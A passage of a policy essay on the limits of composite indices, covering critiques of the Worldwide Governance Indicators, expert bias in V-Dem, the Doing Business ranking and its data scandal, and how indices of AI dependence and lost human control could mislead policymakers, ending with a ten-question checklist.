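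Even taken at face value, the halo effect explained only 1.6% to 5.6% of the variance between countries in government effectiveness. A bias that small matters little when comparing Denmark with Zimbabwe, but it matters more when following one country over time. If a bias accounts for 4% of the variance, its standard deviation is a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Countries differ from each other far more than a typical country changes in a year, so a bias of that size could easily exceed a year of real change.

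The other charge was that the indicators reflect what business wants, such as low taxes and light regulation. Kaufmann and colleagues answered it by comparing one survey of firms with other sources on government effectiveness:

| Compared with the Global Competitiveness Survey of firms | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A second survey of firms | 0.74 |
| A third survey of firms, in former communist countries | 0.43 |
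| A survey of African households | 0.70 |
| Assessments by the World Bank and the African Development Bank | About 0.75 |

If firms had their own idea of good government, they should agree with each other more than with households, and in these figures they don't. The 0.43 correlation is weak evidence, though, because countries with similar histories may differ too little to produce a high one. Firms and households could also agree closely because both take their opinions from the same newspapers.

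### Whether the numbers measure what their names say

In their conference draft *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, Kurtz and Schrank complain that the definition of the rule of law kept changing. It began as respect for the rules that govern how citizens and the state interact, and later came to mean how common crime is likely to be and how well courts, police forces and the enforcement of contracts work. Italy's score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, which put it below Tunisia and Jordan. They ask whether Italy had really changed that much, or whether the new definition gave less credit to the informal relationships on which much of Italian life depends.

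New sources could also explain part of the fall. The indicators drew on 11 sources in 1996 and many more a decade later. Similarly, the AI Overlord Index jumped when the OpenRouter data were added, and the new source could explain part of that jump.

In 2009, Thomas objected more broadly that nobody had shown that the indicators measure the concepts they are named after, so policymakers' use of them was arbitrary. She argued that the definitions had too little basis in theory and that the makers hadn't tested the scores for convergent and discriminant validity.

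Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), who make the indicators, reject the critics' tests in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”*. They imagine a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Their corruption indicator has a correlation of only −0.06 with alphabetical order, so it would fail a test based on this theory. The alphabetical order of the World Bank's three-letter country codes would pass, with a correlation of 0.85. Their point is that if researchers choose the measure of corruption that best predicts poverty, they can't then use it to discover whether corruption causes poverty.

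That is a good reason not to choose indicators by their fit with a disputed theory, but it doesn't justify rejecting validity tests in general, because some predictions follow from the definition. Someone can predict that firms dependent on AI will lose more during an outage without accepting any theory about what causes dependence.

Kaufmann and colleagues added that governance has no agreed definition, that the data were free, and that in three years Thomas hadn't used them to show that the indicators fail. Asking critics for evidence is fair, but the makers had at least as much reason to test the indicators, because they wanted governments and researchers to rely on the scores.

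Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack asked in 2010 whether the six indicators measure six things, one thing or nothing in particular. They tested one explanation in which five of the dimensions cause the sixth, corruption, to rise or fall, and another in which all six reflect a single hidden quality, good government. Both explanations fitted the data well, and they concluded that the indicators were close to a tautology.

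In *Response to: “The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None”*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) point out that both tests rest on the high correlation among the six indicators. Education and earnings are also correlated, perhaps because education raises pay or because clever people get more of both, but nobody concludes that the figures for either are invalid.

They are right that a correlation can't show which of two explanations is correct. For the same reason, it can't show that the six names refer to six separately measured things. Kaufmann and Kraay concede part of this. They say that the dimensions may be correlated partly because the same organisations supply data for several of them, and give this as a reason not to combine the six into one overall score. The Bureau of AI combines five dimensions without showing that they measure five different things.

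### What the World Bank changed in 2025

The revision followed a review by an outside panel. According to the World Bank's *External Review of the Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), the panel asked for clear "health warnings" about limitations and possible biases, more data from developing countries, and tests of how much the results depend on each source and on the weights. The Bank added a usage advisory, published data that make it easier to try other weights, and agreed to convene an advisory panel.

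The new version, first released in December 2025, answers several of the older complaints:

- *Comparisons over time.* The old model set the world average to zero every year, so if every country had improved equally, no score would have moved. The new one lets the average change, keeps each source's α, β and error variance fixed, and recalculates every score back to 1996.
- *Absolute scores.* A new scale runs from 0 to 100. Its anchors are two imaginary countries that get the worst and the best possible mark from every source with global coverage.
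- *Sources.* The Bank added three household surveys, two of them from Asia and the Arab world. It dropped three sources, including two that single governments produce.
- *Political indicators.* It removed 27 that had weak links to economic development, were too vague, or described conditions largely outside a government's control.

Kaufmann and Kraay had defended the old rule for the average by arguing that world averages showed no significant trend, but the revised indicators show significant rises in regulatory quality and government effectiveness. The old rule would have been useless for an index of the whole world's dependence on AI, because the world average is all such an index reports.

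The anchors of the World Bank's scale are more modest than those of the AI Overlord Index. A score of 100 means top marks on every questionnaire, which anyone with the data can work out. The score is not a prediction of what happens to a country that reaches it.

Removing the political indicators creates a new problem. If an index keeps political freedoms only when they help the economy, researchers can't use it as neutral evidence on whether political freedom helps the economy. Jiang and colleagues dropped the right to associate and assemble, for example, because research linking it to economic outcomes is still modest. This comes close to the mistake that Kaufmann and colleagues had warned Thomas about. The practical effect is small, however, since they report a correlation of 0.99 between the scores with and without the 27 indicators.

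The new version also allows one indicator to count in two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this automatically raises the correlation between the two dimensions. The overlap makes Langbein and Knack's question harder to answer.

In five of the six dimensions, the choice and sorting of the data explained more of the difference between the old and new 2023 scores than the new model did. Index builders who publish tests of their weights but not of their choice of sources may therefore be testing the less important decision.

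### Has democracy declined, or have experts become gloomier?

A newer dispute is about whether a mood shared by many experts can skew their ratings. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate aspects of democracy in countries they know. Its data show democracy declining around the world. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at facts that need little judgement, such as how well ruling parties do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

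They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders may be undermining democracy in subtler ways that don't show up in such facts. Little and Meng say they can't rule out a decline that only human judgement can detect, but think the existing evidence doesn't justify claiming one.

Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, defended the second explanation in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, which attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators. Election results and killings of journalists are easy to count, but a government can frighten journalists into silence without killing any. An objective indicator can therefore stay level either because nothing has changed or because the abuse has shifted to forms the indicator doesn't count.

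V-Dem's statistical model only partly protects against a mood that experts share. It estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, partly from experts who rate more than one country. If one expert gives a court system 2 out of 4 where others give 3, the model can identify that expert as strict. But if bad news from around the world leads every expert to mark their own country down by the same amount in the same year, the ratings look the same as if democracy had declined everywhere.

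V-Dem researchers therefore tested directly for pessimism about democracy among the project's experts. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who had rated countries in 2024, and found that 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country, but they may have generalised from the country they knew best.

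To determine the direction of influence, the researchers asked roughly half of the experts about the world first and the rest about their own country first. They also asked about restaurants, a topic unrelated to democracy. In the table, 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement.

| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about their country first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% interval) |
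|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about the state of world democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy at home. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood out of judgments in their own field. This is useful evidence, but the experiment changed only the order of the questions. An expert who has read discouraging news for ten years already has the mood the first question was meant to evoke. The uncertainty interval for the effect on views of democracy also includes effects larger than the one on restaurants.

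The researchers then looked at the ratings these experts had given for 2012 and 2023. Changes in the ratings followed experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world. The gap was smaller for eight indicators that the researchers, with Little's help, chose as most open to bias, with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.12.

A simulation estimated the possible effect of the experts' mood. With experts as gloomy as those in the survey, the predicted change in the main democracy indicators was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. With equally cheerful experts, it was +0.04. Marquardt and colleagues say mood played a minor role at most, and the effect is small compared with the whole scale. But the average change these experts had recorded was also only −0.03. The simulation rests on correlations, so it doesn't show that mood produced the decline, but it does show that a bias can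 be small on the scale and still be large compared with the trend in dispute.

### Experts who read the same news about AI

This problem would be worse for experts who score how much control people have lost to AI. V-Dem's experts know things about their own countries that the world's press doesn't report. The AI experts would all be scoring the whole world, and would often rely on the same few reports from AI companies and the same leaks and alarming incidents.

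Asking more experts would help little. Suppose each expert's own errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the shared mood adds an error of 5. The average of ten experts then has an error of

√(5² + 10²/10) = 5.9 points.

With 100 experts, the error is still 5.1 points. If the experts' errors were independent of one another, the same increase would cut the error by more than two thirds. Replacing the experts with AI models wouldn't solve the problem, since models that learned from similar text or search the same news can share errors too. The AI Dominance Monitor takes its scores from one model's web searches, so it could mistake a month of heavy news coverage for a loss of control.

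An index builder can use a simple experiment to test whether AI news biases a panel's scores. Before scoring, half of the panel could read a summary of the month's AI news while the other half read about something else. If the first half reports more lost control in offices that the news didn't mention, the difference measures the bias. Specific questions would also help, because mood affects answers to "How many working days would this benefits office need to decide claims without AI?" less than answers to "How much control do people still have?"

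Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, propose another check for democracy scores, which is to predict experts' scores from observable features of a country. Applied to AI, this method would predict the panel's scores from countable things such as the share of planted errors that staff catch and the time an office needs to take decisions back from AI. If the panel's scores rose while the predicted ones stayed level, the builder would know to check whether the experts had become more pessimistic or people were losing control in a way that nobody was counting.

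### Indices that mash their data together

Ravallion, who criticised the exchange rates in the Human Development Index, also objected more generally to what he called "mashup" indices, whose producers are largely free to choose the components and weights because existing theory and practice give little guidance. He asked producers to explain what they are measuring, state the trade-offs their formula implies, and test how much the rankings depend on that formula.

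The AI Overlord Index fits this description. No theory justifies combining spending on data centres, mistakes in court filings and code changes on GitHub into one quantity, or weighting them at 12%, 14% and 32%. The Worldwide Governance Indicators fit it less well, because their weights come from a statistical model. But that model is a theory of how sources make errors. It doesn't explain what good government consists of, or why a given question belongs in the rule of law indicator.

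The usual defence of such indices is that every public judgement involves weights, and in an index critics can at least see them. A minister who moves money from courts to clinics is also weighing one against the other. A columnist who writes that AI is taking over is giving more weight to chatbots in offices than to nurses who still make their own decisions.

This is a good reason to publish weights, but it doesn't justify any particular set. The minister is choosing between two real options with known costs, and another minister can choose differently next year. An index applies the same weights for every reader and decision. Readers may also trust it more than a columnist because its scores have decimals. OECD's *Measuring Governance* (2010) argues that even the most carefully constructed composite indicators have limits that many users seem to ignore. The defence is strongest when readers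 can change the weights and see how the results change.

### Which criticisms matter most for AI

Shared errors are a greater danger for an AI index than for the World Bank's governance indices. The World Bank can compare 35 sources across more than 200 economies. Much of the evidence on how AI is used comes from a few companies that sell it, and they have similar reasons to present it as useful and under control. An index for the whole world also has only one case, so its builder can't check whether two sources agree across many places.

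Bias from mood and the economy also matters more, because an AI index reports changes over time. A boom in AI shares could make AI seem more powerful in every survey at once. This bias would cancel out in a ranking of countries if it affected them all equally, but in a single world index it would look like a trend, and a projection such as the Bureau of AI's would carry it forward for years.

The complaint about shifting definitions is also more serious for an index of lost human control than for one of corruption, because researchers have been measuring corruption for much longer. If an index first counts decisions that AI makes and later adds decisions that AI influences, it could rise steeply without any change in the world.

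Thomas's objection is weaker against an index of dependence, provided the builder runs the tests. AI services fail regularly and organisations can switch them off on purpose, whereas researchers can't remove bad government for a week to observe the effect. The mashup criticism also mostly stops applying if the builder measures dependence in dollars, because the definition then determines what to include and how to add it up. It applies in full again if the builder adds lost control to the same number.

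The makers' best argument for using perceptions is also weaker for AI. Officials who take bribes try to leave no record, whereas software that decides benefit claims can log every decision, every override and how long each took. An index of lost control could rely much more on such records than an index of corruption can. Its builder would first have to get them from the companies and governments that hold them, some of which would prefer a low score.

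## Whether such indices help or mislead policymakers

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is the best-documented case of an index that influenced governments. It prompted reforms in many countries before a scandal over altered data ended it in 2021. The annual report began in 2003 and grew to cover 190 economies. It counted the procedures, days and fees the law required for a hypothetical firm to do things like register or get a building permit. Lawyers, accountants and other experts supplied the figures. The Bank averaged 41 sub-scores into ten indicators, averaged those with equal weights into a total, and ranked countries by it.

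The World Bank meant the ranking to put pressure on governments. Its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win" (quoted in Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, *The Power of Ranking*, 2019). Leaders in Algeria, Malawi, Mali and other countries soon asked the Bank for advice on improving their positions rather than on regulation in general.

### Whether governments changed their laws

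*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that the 2010 to 2020 editions of *Doing Business* recorded 2,960 favourable reforms in 184 economies. Governments might have made many of these reforms anyway, so Doshi and colleagues looked for signs that the ranking itself had an effect.

Doshi and colleagues first studied four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries. All four fell faster after 2006, when the World Bank first ranked every country. When they allowed for a steady trend over time, the change remained only for the number of procedures and the cost, and both results were statistically weak. The estimates imply about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs at first, growing to reductions of about 9% and 15% over the years. The Bank ranked all countries at once, so there was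 no unranked group for comparison. It had also published some of the data since 2002, so the full effect of publication may have been larger.

More than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. These countries did better between 2007 and 2014:

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
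| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Doshi and colleagues take the last row as a sign that committees picked the reforms that would raise the ranking most. But nobody knows when each committee started, and governments already keen on reform may have been more likely to set one up.

The third test was an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All read the same four economic figures about an unnamed country. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third got no rank. On a seven-point scale, the first group was 1.13 points more willing to recommend investing than the second. The group without a rank was almost as willing as the first, so the difference came mostly from the bad rank putting investors off. The experiment suggests that governments had some reason to fear a low rank, though it doesn't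 show that rankings change real investment.

The ranking probably did speed up reform, though by how much is uncertain. Whether the reforms were worth making is a separate question.

### Reforms made for the score

India's government organised much of its business policy around the ranking. Prime Minister Narendra Modi aimed to raise the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. A government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly, and India cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked its own states on a 98-point plan. Officials lobbied the Bank for better scores, and India eventually rose 30 places in one year.

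Some of these changes may well have helped firms, but a procedure that is faster on paper can still be slow in practice. A panel of outside economists reviewed the ranking for the Bank. Their report, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), cites a comparison of the ranking's data with the Bank's surveys of real firms. Across countries, the two sources' figures for the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated. The questions weren't identical, but a minister who relied on the ranking would have learned very little about what firms went through.

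The formula also gave 62.5% of the total weight to measures that rewarded less time, cost or paperwork, and only 11.9% to outputs and outcomes observed in practice. Lower business taxes raised a country's score until the Bank stopped giving extra credit for rates below about 26% of profits. Officials told the panel that some governments had resisted sound advice because following it would have hurt their scores.

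There was little evidence that better scores led to better economies. The Bank cited research to justify nine of its indicators, but only one of those papers tested whether *changes* in an indicator went with improvements in the economy. Alfaro and colleagues also cite a 2014 review by two World Bank economists, which found that most reforms to help very small firms register increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all.

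Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming and found no systematic evidence of it, although countries often began with the easier reforms. But a government could improve its score without cheating by making real changes to the rules the index measured, while neglecting ports, roads and public safety, which barely affected the score.

### The altered data

The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate its Doing Business ranking. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how the ranking itself came under pressure.

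In October 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained about China's rank. The final draft put China 85th, down from 78th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to calculate the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. According to the investigators, she and an adviser then pressed for other changes. Staff looked for data points open to reasonable doubt and changed three of them. China's score rose by less than one point, which returned it to 78th.

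The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.

Two years later, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Staff changed Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects Doing Business measured, so a better result would also make the Bank's advice look effective. Azerbaijan dropped off the list after a manager refused to credit some of its reforms, although the team had checked its data and confirmed most of them. NDTV reports that, according to an internal audit, managers had pressured nine of 15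 staff to manipulate data. The Bank later corrected the results, and BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that China went back to 85th, Saudi Arabia lost first place and Azerbaijan rejoined the ten most improved.

Even without manipulation, the ranking could mislead. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, suggested that it had altered the rankings to hurt Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought manipulation was unlikely but the numbers still weren't credible. Alfaro and colleagues attribute the swings Romer complained about to changes in method, but a Chilean voter who saw the country's rank fall would naturally have blamed the government.

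On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) ended its Doing Business report. The outside panel had instead recommended that the Bank keep collecting the data, survey more real firms, and drop the total score and the ranking. In 2013 an earlier panel had also proposed dropping the ranking, but the Bank's managers kept it because it attracted interest.

The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. It surveys firms as well as experts, and it assesses public services and how well things work in practice, in addition to the rules. It scores these three areas and ten topics separately, with no overall ranking. A government can still target one of these scores, but it can no longer lobby for a higher overall rank.

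### An index that improved conduct

The Aid Transparency Index, produced by the campaign group Publish What You Fund, rates how much donors disclose about the aid they give. In 2020 it covered 47 donors and used 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise*). Dan Honig and Kate Weaver studied its effects using statistics and interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries. *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, Publish What You Fund's summary of the study, reports that the index gained significant influence over donors by setting clear benchmarks. It had authority because it was independent and its ratings were checked with donors and outside reviewers. But donors' responses varied widely (Honig and Weaver 2019, *A Race to the Top?*).

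This index's goal was easier to achieve than that of Doing Business. A donor that publishes its budgets to raise its score has become more transparent, whatever its motives, while firms may notice no difference when a government shortens a legal procedure to raise its score. But transparency is a modest goal. Weaver says the real promise is better and more accountable aid, which a donor's score for publishing data can't show.

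### When an index helps

An index is most likely to help when it has a named user, informs a decision that the user can make, and has components that the user can change. Suppose a bank supervisor is deciding whether to require banks to have a second AI supplier. An index that shows the share of each bank's loss that the largest supplier could cause alone would help with that decision, and the supervisor could use it again the next year to see whether the rule had worked.

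A minister who learns that the AI Overlord Index stands at 40.5 doesn't know what to do, because no ministry is responsible for everything it measures, and reducing the number of code changes on GitHub might not increase human control.

Doing Business met all three conditions, since ministers used it to choose which laws to change. An index therefore has to meet a fourth condition: improving a component must produce the result people want. For an index of dependence, the outage tests and take-back exercises can provide evidence of this.

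### How an index of AI dependence could mislead

A government that tries to lower its dependence score could do harm where AI saves lives, as in a hypothetical health service that uses AI to find cancers early.

| Policy | Lives saved a year | Lives saved a year if AI failed | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Stop using AI | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Keep AI and train staff to work without it | 100 | 85 | 15 |

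Abandoning AI gives the best dependence score but leads to 40 more deaths a year. Training staff is clearly better, but it comes second on the index. An index based on how many hospitals use AI would be worse still, because training wouldn't improve the score at all. The builder should publish the benefits of AI next to the loss on withdrawal, and governments shouldn't make a low score a goal in itself. The Independent Evaluation Group drew a similar lesson from Doing Business. It found that rankings strongly motivate governments, and advised against using such indicators as explicit targets for reform.

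A new law can also hide a loss of control. The small fall in the AI Overlord Index in January 2026 is an example:

| | December 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026, if the gauge hadn't moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total before brakes | 33.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Gauge of AI rules in force | 31.7 | 39.0 | 31.7 |
| Index | 30.3 | 30.2 | 30.9 |

The last column uses the formula inferred from the Bureau of AI's published figures. Without the jump in the gauge, the index would have risen by 0.6 points instead of falling by 0.1. A minister could have presented the fall as proof that new rules were working, even though the dimensions those rules were supposed to improve had worsened overall.

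The formula also gives a law more credit when the situation is worse. The jump in the gauge took about 0.7 points off the index in January. If the total before brakes had been 80, the same jump would have taken off about 1.8 points, even if the rules were no better at restoring control. The gauge also affects the projected date for the end of human control. If the gauge had stayed at 31.7 until October, that date would have been June 2031 instead of December.

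An index that measures control well does not need to give separate credit for laws. If a law lets people overturn more of an AI system's wrong decisions, the share they overturn will rise and the index will improve, so deducting points for the law as well would count the same improvement twice. If the law changes nothing, the deduction rewards a government for passing it. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* makes a related point, that counting laws measures the inputs to governance rather than its results. It suggests tracking how fast regulators investigate, how often they enforce the rules, whether they have enough staff, and how many incidents occur per hour of use.

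Officials should not base decisions about staff training on a date projected from a straight line through 12 months of data, because the date can mislead them. Those who believe they have until December 2031 may put off training staff this year, while others may conclude that it is already too late to bother.

### The alternatives and their costs

A dashboard needs no weights. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI against human abilities on a five-level scale in nine areas, including language, vision and problem solving. They don't measure what people would lose without AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators, published indicators in 2025 for monitoring AI in finance. These are more relevant to dependence because they cover reliance on outside suppliers and how concentrated those suppliers are.

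A dashboard would have made the January 2026 figures harder to misread, since it would have shown the rise in the total and the rise in the gauge separately. The drawback is that readers have to weigh the indicators themselves. A minister can quote the one indicator that improved and ignore eight that got worse, and a journalist may not report any of the indicators.

Separate indices for each sector suit regulators, who usually have power over only one. A hospital regulator could track deaths and delayed treatment, and a bank regulator could track failed payments, without anyone having to decide how many failed payments equal one death. But separate indices can miss dependencies that sectors share. If hospitals, banks and freight companies all rely on the same AI supplier, each regulator might report a manageable risk even though one failure at that supplier could stop all three. Somebody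 would still have to study shared suppliers.

Policymakers can turn measurements into rules by setting thresholds for human participation. For example, a government could require every benefits office to catch at least 70% of planted errors and to be able to decide claims without AI within five working days. An office that failed either test, however well it did on the other, would have to train staff or use AI for fewer decisions. Officials could see from the failed test what needed fixing.

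The main drawback of thresholds is that somebody has to choose them, and offices will aim for just above them. An office that catches 71% of errors passes and one that catches 69% fails, though the difference may be luck. Offices can also meet a badly chosen threshold without meaningful human participation. If the rule only requires a person to approve each decision, an office can comply by having one employee click "approve" 1,000 times a day.

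### The case for a single number

Supporters of a single number argue that people ignore everything else. In 2005, World Bank staff defended the ranking in the Bank's Doing Business report by saying that politicians, journalists and development experts could easily understand it, and that this created pressure to reform. The economist Steve Hanke argued that removing the ranks would completely destroy the report's credibility and its usefulness for changing policy. The Bank's managers added that a ranking gets people talking, that they can then discuss the details, and that somebody else would publish a ranking if the Bank didn't.

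A composite index can attract attention. From 2010 to 2017, Doing Business got more mentions in online media than seven rival business indices combined. Slow changes are easy to neglect, so a government may need a widely reported number before it will pay for staff training or a second supplier.

The other arguments are weaker. Conversations about a ranking don't always turn to the details. In China's case, officials and the Bank's leaders spent weeks on the rank itself. Other people may publish their own totals, but Alfaro and colleagues think that the Bank and its clients would take these less seriously, and regard that as an advantage. The same applies to AI, where a government can ignore a doubtful index published by a website, but an official index can end up in laws, budgets and election campaigns.

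The attention that a single number attracts is a good reason to publish it only if trying to improve the number does little harm. A dependence index in dollars could meet that condition if the benefits of AI were shown beside it. The AI Overlord Index couldn't, because a government could improve its score without making anyone less dependent or giving anyone more control.

### A ten-minute checklist

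A policymaker can put these questions to any index of dependence on AI or lost human control, at about a minute each:

1. *Which decision will the index inform?* If there isn't one, treat the index as news and don't base policy on it.
2. *What does it measure?* Check whether the indicators cover use, dependence, reliance on a few suppliers or lost control, whatever the title says.
3. *What do 0 and 100 mean?* If nobody can describe what the world would look like at 100, ignore the level and any projected date.
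4. *Which components moved?* If some rose and others fell, discuss those instead of the total.
5. *Does the score give credit for laws or promises?* If so, look at the figure without that credit.
6. *Did the sources or the method change?* If they did, ask for the trend using only the sources available throughout.
7. *What is the cheapest way to improve the score?* If it is to switch off useful AI or to pass a law that nobody enforces, don't set the score as a target.
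8. *How uncertain is the result?* A range that comes only from changing the weights is too narrow.
9. *Who could gain from a better score?* Be wary if the publisher also sells advice on how to improve it, or if the people being scored supply the data and nobody checks it.
10. *Has the index predicted anything outside itself?* Look for evidence that places with high scores lost more during an AI outage, or took longer to take decisions back.
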